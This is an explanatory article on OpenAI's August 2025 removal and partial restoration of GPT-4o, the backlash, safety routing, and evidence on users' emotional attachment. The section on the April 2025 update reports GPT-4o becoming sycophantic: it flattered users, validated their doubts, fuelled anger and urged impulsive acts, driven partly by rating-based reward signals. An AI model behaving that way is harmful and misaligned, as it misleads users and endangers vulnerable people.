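# OpenAI's partial reversal on GPT-4o and Sam Altman's statements on users' attachment to it

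## The removal of GPT-4o and the Reddit question session, 7–8 August 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, until 7 August 2025, when the company launched its successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested, some because the change disrupted their work and some because they felt they had lost a companion. By noon the next day, Pacific time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back for subscribers to the 20-dollar-a-month Plus plan. GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

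### GPT-4o and the update of April 2025

Most people who used ChatGPT in early 2025 used GPT-4o, usually without choosing it. Free users got it until they reached a message limit, and paying users found it preselected in the model picker, the menu for choosing which model answers.

The name GPT-4o covered a series of versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. OpenAI often described these updates loosely. In its *Model Release Notes* for the August 2024 update, it said that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not explain exactly how the answers differed. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that the model would use more emojis, but early testers reported fewer in March.

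OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal that drew on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

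OpenAI's tests missed this because none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the users' approval, launched anyway, and later said that decision was wrong.

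OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. It promised to tell users in advance about changes to its models, even subtle ones. Three months later it removed GPT-4o and published a release note about the removal the same day.

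### The router and the reasons for the change

By the summer of 2025, the model picker offered paying users models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Newcomers could not easily tell from the names that the last three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing before GPT-5's launch.

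OpenAI meant GPT-5 to remove the need to choose a model. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), described a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for hard ones, and a router (also called the autoswitcher) that picks between them for each message. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools required and explicit wording such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and measured correctness. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking themselves from a reduced menu.

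On 10 August Altman supplied supporting figures, which showed that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher who copied the figures to his blog, took them to show how few people had ever used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o. The starting figures support this, since 93% of Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models they were paying for on a typical day. The later rise is weaker evidence, because the router was now sending people's messages to a reasoning model whether or not they had asked for one, and Altman gave no measure of whether the answers improved. The figures also do not distinguish users who stayed with GPT-4o out of inertia from users who preferred it.

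Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also gave simplicity as the motive. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview taped a few days after the launch, he told the journalist Alex Heath that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said average users found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question and had repeatedly asked OpenAI to choose for them.

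Not everyone believed this. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 ad monetization and the superapp* argued that central control over what free users see prepares the way for making money from them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, suspected that GPT-5's curt manner had something to do with cutting costs. Turley granted that old models cost money to serve, "some more than others". OpenAI's actions fit either account. It kept running the older models for developers and its more expensive plans, so taking them from Plus subscribers did not shut any of them down. But limiting them to the customers who paid most is roughly what a company short of computing power would do. Turley's denial remains the only direct testimony on the motive, and he is not a disinterested witness.

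According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on 11 December 2025 the company stopped automatically switching users on the free and low-cost Go plans to a reasoning model, and let them choose reasoning from a menu instead.

OpenAI had also deliberately given the new default model a different manner from the old one. On prompts that OpenAI had written to provoke flattery, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, though neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversation. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and sparing with emojis, and it acknowledged that cutting sycophancy can lower users' satisfaction.

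### Which models went, and for whom

OpenAI's release notes of 7 August, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), listed eight models for removal: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and the reasoning models o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (Ars Technica, 2025) put the number at about nine, depending on how one counts. Existing conversations remained, but a different model continued them. Chats begun with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking, those begun with o3-pro in GPT-5 Pro, and those begun with the other removed models, including GPT-4o, in GPT-5.

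Willison observed that ordinary consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for building them into other software, kept all of them and could expect advance notice of any retirement. One ChatGPT user felt deceived as well as surprised. In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a post on OpenAI's forum, this user reported a written assurance from June 2025 that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5 came out. The only evidence for this claim is the user's word.

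OpenAI's statements seem to conflict on whether Pro subscribers kept the older models. Its release notes listed those models as retired and made no exception, but Turley told Heath that OpenAI had been "very, very adamant" about preserving all the old models for subscribers to Pro, the 200-dollar plan, and had done so. Both statements hold if "retired" means removed from the standard menu. BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced, before any backlash, a "legacy models" setting that let Pro, Team and Enterprise customers use the older models. *GPT-5 is out*, a summary of the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, also said that Pro users would keep their access. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a page for business customers with the same title as the launch post, OpenAI gave Team users 60 more days with five of the older models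 and told Enterprise administrators to switch them on in their settings. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* reported the same 60 days for Enterprise and Edu.

| Customer | Access to older models after 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Free | None |
| Plus (20 dollars a month) | None |
| Pro (200 dollars a month) | Kept, through the "legacy models" setting |
| Team | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini for 60 days |
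| Enterprise and Edu | Kept for 60 days; Enterprise administrators had to enable them |
| Developers using the API | Unchanged |

OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it had restored GPT-4o after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", which is odd if Pro users had never lost it. Perhaps some of them had not found the setting, or feared that it would not last, but OpenAI did not explain. The protest makes most sense as one by people on the Free and Plus plans. Turley said as much when he called it a "miss" that OpenAI had not realised how many power users it had outside Pro.

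### The question session of 8 August

OpenAI had scheduled a Reddit "ask me anything" (AMA) session for Friday 8 August, in which Altman and several colleagues would answer questions about GPT-5. By then, r/ChatGPT, a subreddit that OpenAI does not run, had turned against the launch. Ars Technica reported that a thread titled "GPT-5 is horrible" quickly passed 4,000 comments. News reports, including Creative Collaboration's *GPT-5 is getting panned on Reddit as Sam Altman preps for AMA* (2025), gave the session's start time as 2:00 p.m. That must be Eastern time (11:00 a.m. Pacific), since Altman's main answer on GPT-4o came shortly before noon in California.

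Some users complained that they had lost a useful tool. One whom Willison quoted relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a model for professional coders. Others found that the routines they had built around particular models no longer worked, or suspected that the router was sending them to a cheaper model. Some were grieving, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. From the session itself, most reporters quoted the line "BRING BACK 4o GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend".

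Altman gave a technical explanation for complaints that GPT-5 was worse. He wrote that there had been a "sev", an engineers' term for a serious incident, the day before. The autoswitcher "was out of commission for a chunk of the day", he said, and as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He said that the model would seem smarter from then on and that OpenAI was also adjusting the point at which the router sends a question to the reasoning model. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* places this statement at the end of the session. Altman posted nearly the same text on X that day, and Willison (2025) preserved that post.

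Because the router was broken, people who tried GPT-5 on 7 August may well have judged it by answers that the full system would not have given. thezvi found it hard to tell whether reviewers were reacting to GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking or the router. The fault would explain wrong answers to hard questions, but it hardly explains why users found the new model cold. Demands for GPT-4o also continued after Altman had announced the repair.

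Altman also promised to double the message limits for Plus subscribers, which according to BGR meant an increase from 80 to 160 GPT-5 messages every three hours. He said he would show users more clearly which model was answering them and make it easier to trigger the reasoning model manually. He maintained that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in every area, including writing, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). Many in the thread told him he was wrong.

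Over about an hour, Altman went from saying OpenAI was considering GPT-4o's return to committing to it. CNET's *After User Backlash, OpenAI Is Bringing Back Older ChatGPT Models* reported the early position, that OpenAI was "looking at" an option for Plus subscribers to keep the model. When a user asked for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to be kept alongside GPT-5, Altman replied that the company was "looking into this now". He called the dead-friend comment an "evocative image" and added that OpenAI was "working on something now". At about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, he answered a user who had asked why OpenAI was dropping the older models when people have different styles of communication. He wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o", thanked users for the feedback "(and the passion!)", and said "we are going to bring it back for plus users". He added that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to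 support it."

On X, the same pledge read "We will let Plus users choose to continue to use 4o." Willison updated his own post with Altman's reply six minutes after the reply appeared, which confirms that Altman made the pledge on Friday, 8 August. Some accounts, including Platformer's, date it to Sunday, 10 August, probably because Altman posted again that day about higher limits for reasoning and reporters writing after the weekend combined the two announcements.

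OpenAI reversed itself roughly a day after the launch, too soon to have learned much from cancellations or falling use. Several users in the thread said they had cancelled, but Turley told Heath the following week that usage and growth looked good. He added that one has to spend time where the heaviest users gather because "the data might not actually show their sentiment". By his account, OpenAI reversed itself because of what it was reading on Reddit and X. The company has published no figures that contradict this.

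The promise covered only GPT-4o, though users had also asked for GPT-4.1 and other models. It excluded free users, who make up the great majority of ChatGPT's audience and had lost GPT-4o on the same day as paying users. It also set no duration. When Heath asked how long GPT-4o would now be around, Turley still answered "Not yet", and he committed to warning people before any retirement.

In his reply, Altman also did not say why people wanted the model back. In a longer post on X later that day, he admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated how much some of the things that people like in GPT-4o matter" and mentioned emojis and warmth as examples of differing tastes, but he did not fully explain the demand. Only days earlier, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Altman named only usage as a test for the model's future.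 Message counts cannot distinguish a novelist who likes GPT-4o's prose from someone who relies on its approval, and in April OpenAI had already launched a bad version of the model because the people who tried it liked it.

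## What paying users got back, August–October 2025

OpenAI kept Altman's Reddit promise over the weekend of 9–10 August and went further on 12 August. By then, subscribers could again use most of the models they had lost on 7 August. But in late September, OpenAI began overriding their choice of model for some messages.

### The older models return

At first, according to BGR, Plus subscribers had to turn on "Show legacy models" in the settings to get GPT-4o, which then appeared in a submenu of the model picker. It was the only older model the setting gave them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-4o is back* described the model as hidden, "almost as if OpenAI doesn't want you to find it". Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had already built the setting for its more expensive plans, and opening it to Plus was the quickest way to keep its promise.

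On Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced on X that GPT-4o was back in the model picker by default for all paying users. VentureBeat listed the plans as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu. A renamed setting, "Show additional models", added others. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini appeared alongside GPT-4o on its writer's Plus account in Europe.

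GPT-4.5 did not come back for Plus subscribers, who had been able to use it before the launch, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Altman reserved it for Pro because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. On the same day, Turley told Heath that cost had nothing to do with replacing GPT-4o. The two statements are compatible because they concern different models, but Altman's shows that cost did decide which of the removed models a $20 subscriber could use.

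### Auto, Fast and Thinking

The 12 August update also replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking in the picker with three GPT-5 options: Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto kept the router, Fast answered instantly, and Thinking took longer to give better answers. BGR's writer also had a fourth option, Thinking mini, which reasoned more briefly. Altman expected most people to want Auto.

Reports differ on who got these settings. Thurrott wrote that all users would see them. Android Authority, in a guide to GPT-5's limits, said that free users had only the automatically switching version, limited to ten messages every five hours, and listed the manual choices under Plus. Android Authority is probably right, since OpenAI's release notes of 7 August said the picker was for paid plans.

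Plus subscribers could now send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week, up from 200 at launch. After that, they could continue with Thinking mini. Messages that the router automatically sent to the reasoning model did not count towards the limit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI described the new limit on its website as a "temporary increase" that would soon revert. The fifteenfold increase within a week is evidence against some users' suspicion that OpenAI used the router to save money, though the company may have been spending more to calm its customers.

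The new settings partly undid the design OpenAI had announced five days earlier, when it wrote in its release notes that GPT-5 "simplifies ChatGPT to a single auto-switching system". Before the launch, Plus subscribers could choose among seven models that OpenAI then removed. With the extra setting turned on, BGR's writer now had eight choices, more than before the launch: four versions of GPT-5 and four older models.

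GPT-5 remained the default, OpenAI hid most of the older models until a subscriber asked for them, and free users still had only the single system. BGR therefore went too far in concluding that the idea of a single model that decides for itself when to reason "isn't working as intended". OpenAI did give up the idea that the same arrangement would suit its paying customers. On 17 September it gave them another control, which set how long GPT-5 Thinking spent on an answer. Plus and Business subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. OpenAI said that some users had found the answers too slow.

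OpenAI also made the router's choice of model easier to see. The Decoder reported that users could now hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written the answer.

### How long GPT-4o would stay

In a post on 12 August, Altman made a new commitment on GPT-4o: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Four days earlier, he had said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support the model. His "if" now implied that OpenAI might never retire it, but he did not specify how much notice users would get.

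Turley made a similar commitment the same day, and *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reported it as a change of policy. In the full interview, Turley told Heath that OpenAI had to "give people some level of predictability when there's a major change". He said enterprise customers and developers already had this, so extending it to everyone else was a smaller step than it might seem. He promised only to warn people, and was still working out whether ChatGPT should have a fixed schedule for retiring models, though Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reported that schedule as settled.

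OpenAI already knew how to give consumers notice before the backlash. On 7 August, the day it removed GPT-4o without notice, it told users of Standard Voice Mode, an older voice feature, that it would retire the feature in 30 days. On 9 September it postponed that retirement too, because the feature was "special to some folks".

Turley said he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to retire it. But he wanted to find out whether people were attached to the model itself or to particular qualities, such as its warmth, which OpenAI could build into GPT-5. If it was the qualities, he said, there might be "a different set of solutions". Subscribers therefore kept access with no end date, while OpenAI was already working on a substitute. In January 2026, OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o.

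Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model when ChatGPT's usage was growing anyway. Turley answered that a good product serves both extremes, the average user and the power user, and that the middle is usually a bad place to be. He said "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" tend to ruin products. He compared ChatGPT to Apple's macOS, which is simple for most people but lets anyone who wants more control change the settings or type commands in the terminal. Similarly, about 90% of ChatGPT's users would get the simple version, and a "vocal minority" could turn on the full list of models.

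The comparison fits the "Show additional models" setting well, but it fits GPT-4o less well. From 12 August OpenAI showed GPT-4o to every subscriber by default, which suggests that it did not think of the model's users as a few enthusiasts. Access also differs, since anyone who owns a Mac can open the terminal, but free users of ChatGPT could not get GPT-4o through any setting.

### The paywall

GPT-4o had been free within limits but now cost at least 20 dollars a month. This was an ordinary price rise for someone who had used it as a writing tool, but critics objected that some of the people now being charged depended on it emotionally.

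Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* argued that the fee left "a lot of vulnerable users in the lurch". It quoted a Reddit user who reported deeper depression and a relapse into an eating disorder since OpenAI's changes, and who warned that some people were "completely reliant" on the models. This single account cannot establish that the removal caused the relapse, but it illustrates the kind of user who might feel unable to refuse the subscription.

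The other Windows Central article, by Kevin Okemwa, went further and suggested that OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-4o to sell subscriptions, after a "free hit" that got people hooked. Okemwa offered no evidence of such a plan, and the sequence of events makes one unlikely, because a company that wanted to sell access to GPT-4o would have left it in the 20-dollar plan.

OpenAI also argued that its business gave it no reason to exploit attachment. Turley told Heath that the product is free and people subscribe if they like it, so OpenAI has no particular incentive to maximise the time they spend in it. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to be addictive, although a subscription business does need people to like the product enough to keep paying. But it does not answer the complaint about the paywall, because once GPT-4o was available only to subscribers, OpenAI earned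 money from people who subscribed because they were attached to it, whether or not it had intended to.

Altman came closest to giving a reason for leaving out free users when he posted a list of priorities for computing power around the same time. According to The Stack, OpenAI would first make sure that paying ChatGPT users got more total usage than before GPT-5, then serve developers up to the capacity it had already committed to them, and only then improve quality for the free tier. Altman expected the shortage to ease because OpenAI was roughly doubling its computing capacity over the next five months. These priorities make it understandable that OpenAI did not offer GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people, but they don't explain why it gave those who had come to depend on the model no transition period, which would have required far less computing power than permanent access.

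### Safety routing

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detected signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI justified the change by saying that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The company was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who had died by suicide after months of interactions with ChatGPT (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*).

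On the weekend of 27–28 September, some users noticed that a different model was answering in conversations they had set to GPT-4o or GPT-5. Turley then explained on X that OpenAI had started testing "a new safety routing system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", he wrote, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. It chose the model separately for each message, so one reply could come from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. Bellan also quoted Turley describing the test as a way to learn from real use "before a wider rollout".

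The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than "acute distress". Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user, argued in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that in practice the router also reacted to friendly remarks and to questions about the chatbot's persona. The evidence is thin, consisting of 48 exchanges from conversations where the user had given ChatGPT a name and a character, analysed with help from a language model. The exchanges may show that harmless messages sometimes set off the router, but not how often, and Turley gave no figure for that either.

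Many subscribers objected to the routing itself as much as to its errors. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn it off and that it was hard to tell when a switch had happened. One user he quoted complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "basically UI theater", meaning that the menu did not offer a real choice. On OpenAI's forum, the subscriber who started the thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* asked for an opt-out or a way to lock the model. Another wrote that an imaginary political scenario had been enough to trigger a switch.

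These subscribers were right that OpenAI was disregarding their selection, because it had said in advance that it would. "Silent" is also a reasonable description, since the system names the model only to users who ask. OpenAI can defend the override only by arguing that some messages are risky enough to justify it. That argument is strong when a person is in crisis, especially as OpenAI had already admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion and dependency, but it is much weaker for an affectionate remark. The routing also most affected the people who had fought for GPT-4o's return, because many of them wanted it for emotional conversation, and those messages were the most likely to be sent to another model.

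On 3 October, OpenAI changed the system to send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model in the GPT-5 family, when a user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. According to OpenAI, it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so its users got quicker replies to these messages, but the replies still did not come from GPT-4o.

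Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI set that standard itself, and the figure does not measure how many of the messages OpenAI rerouted had needed special care.

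## Altman's post on attachment and vulnerable users, and the evidence for it

On 10 August 2025, two days after promising to bring GPT-4o back, Altman published a long post on X about people's attachment to the model. He described it as "just my current thinking, and not yet an official OpenAI position". Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* includes the full text, copied from screenshots.

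### What Altman claimed

Altman began by saying that people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He offered no comparison, but there were precedents. Users of two companion chatbots, Replika and Soulmate, had also described losing them as a death, according to research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Replika users did so after the app removed erotic role-play in 2023, and Soulmate users after the app closed. Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff were already arguing about emotionally dependent Replika users in 2020, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

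The reaction in August 2025 was new because people mourned one version of a general-purpose product while the product itself continued. Turley told Heath that he had not expected such strong feelings about "a particular model versus maybe the product overall". The feelings lasted into February 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted a user who wrote that every model can say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

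Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" attachment "for the past year or so". This fits the date of its first study of the subject, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this does not establish whether heavy use caused their problems or people with problems used ChatGPT more. The tracking also had large gaps, since OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress in spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

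Altman then admitted, in parentheses, that OpenAI had been wrong to remove older models so abruptly when people relied on them for their work, but he did not extend the apology to people who had lost a companion. The technology blog Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber from the first group, who had used GPT-4o for creative work, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing, and cancelled when all of them disappeared overnight.

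Most of the post concerned vulnerable users. Altman wrote that most people can tell reality from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot", and that an AI should not reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He thought the right response to such extreme cases was fairly clear and worried more about subtle ones. He said OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting "what they really want".

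Altman wrote that many people used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, and that this "can be really good!" If users got good advice, moved towards their own goals and grew more satisfied with life over the years, OpenAI would be proud, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. He thought it would be bad if they felt better after each conversation but were unknowingly drifting away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)", or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. By this test, affection for a model or long hours with it would not be enough to call someone's use unhealthy. This is a more demanding test than the one he had set on Reddit two days earlier, when he said that how long GPT-4o stayed would depend on usage.

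Altman expected billions of people to talk to an AI about their most important decisions, and he said this made him "uneasy". He was hopeful because OpenAI could measure its effects better than makers of earlier technology could. For example, ChatGPT could ask users about their progress on short-term and long-term goals, and OpenAI could explain complicated issues to its models.

### The dinner with reporters

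On Thursday 14 August, Altman, Turley and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco and answered most questions on the record. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes the best-known remark from The Verge's account: "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". Its headline applies the remark to the whole launch, although Altman said only "some things". According to Futurism, Altman also said at the dinner that developers' use of OpenAI's models had doubled in 48 hours and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day.

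Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would welcome a better model. It had not considered the parasocial relationships, or one-sided emotional bonds, that some users had with GPT-4o. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, Altman said, "I had not an ounce of that."

Altman put the share of users with "unhealthy" relationships with ChatGPT at "way under" 1%. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so he meant fewer than 7 million people. That leaves a wide range, since a tenth of 1% would be 700,000. None of the published accounts defines "unhealthy" or explains how he reached the estimate.

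Altman also distinguished between people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT, whom OpenAI had been "aware of and thinking about", and "hundreds of millions of other people" who did not. He said the larger group had got used to a chatbot that supported them and would "validate certain things". OpenAI had been watching the smaller group, which helps explain why the protest evidently surprised it even though Altman said it had tracked attachment for a year. The estimate of under 1% is also only partly reassuring, because a count of unhealthy relationships would miss a mild effect on hundreds of millions of people. The sycophantic update of April 2025 had shown that people can like validation that does them no good. But Altman gave no evidence that so many people had got used to the chatbot's support or missed it.

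### What the protesters wrote

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected the 1,482 public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it expressed, finding none in 59% of the posts. About 27% of all the posts (402) showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% (192) showed practical dependence on it. Almost half of the posts that showed practical dependence also showed attachment (93 posts, or 6.3% of the total).

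The 13% figure is a poor guide to how many people wrote about work. Lai's counts for the separate themes imply that most of the posts it counts fall under "personal relevance", which covers feeling confident, validated and understood. Only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, concerned productivity or automating tasks. The 27% figure probably understates attachment, because the researchers marked 489 posts, a third of the total, as treating the model as more than a tool.

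Altman had apologised for the complaint that was less common under this hashtag. Part of the imbalance arises because the hashtag names only one model, so someone who missed o3 for technical work had little reason to use it.

Many posts expressed anger at losing the choice of model. One user wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate. Lai used a word search to test whether this anger went with demands for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or democracy, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief.

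Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into collective protest, but a correlation across nine days of posts can't establish that. Some of the correlation may come from similarities between the word lists, since "removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights language. The search also missed about 90% of the posts in which the human readers had found a loss of choice. Its published accuracy figures imply that the readers found one in about 45% of all posts, and an explicit one in about 23%, which would make lost choice roughly as common a theme as attachment.

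*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examines 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. It reports attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito sorted the posts into six categories, had GPT-5 Thinking sort them independently, and then settled the 27 cases where the two disagreed. Ambiguous posts were put in the category with the stronger emotional tone, which would tend to raise the figures for attachment. Naito attributes the difference between the languages to culture, arguing that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. The study did not test this explanation, and different kinds of people may have been posting in each language. Still, the size of the gap is a reason not to generalise from English-language posts to ChatGPT's users worldwide.

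Neither study can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. People who did not mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to post about it, and just ten of the 381 accounts in Lai's study wrote 28% of its 1,482 posts. People may also exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience.

Some protesters may not have written their own messages. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" reported receiving many requests to bring back GPT-4o that were "clearly written by 4o", and found this "a bit hair raising". Another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written the messages, presumably meaning that people had begun to write like the model. Naito removed posts that looked machine-written, but Lai kept automated accounts in the sample.

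The posts are also poor evidence about anyone's mental health. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) equated the "small percentage" who cannot tell fiction from reality with the people who protested loudest on Reddit. Altman had not written that, and the protesters' words often contradict it. One user in Lai's sample loved GPT-4o and credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression, but plainly knew it was a language model, adding "he's not just LLM, code to me".

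### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October, OpenAI published its own estimates of how many people showed signs of distress or emotional reliance in their conversations with ChatGPT. It first wrote detailed guides to the signs that count, which it calls taxonomies, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the total the two reporters give.

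| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures are consistent with Altman's "way under" 1%. They add up to 0.37% of users, or about 3 million people, and the actual total is lower because, as OpenAI notes, the categories overlap.

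But the result depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to count. Under its guide to emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. It would not count someone who loved GPT-4o but otherwise lived a full life, or someone who had merely grown used to the model's approval. The estimates also cover people active in a given week, so the share who show such signs at some point in a year must be higher. And because OpenAI took the sample after it had moved free users to GPT-5, the figures are weak evidence about attachment to GPT-4o.

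Detection errors matter more than usual when cases are this rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag one who is ill and about ten who are not. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and wrote that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It did not publish the rate of false alarms or missed cases, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

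Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This range doesn't conflict with OpenAI's figures, because it describes how many people might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted those who showed signs of trouble in a particular week. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are strong evidence that serious harm occurs, but not of how common it is.

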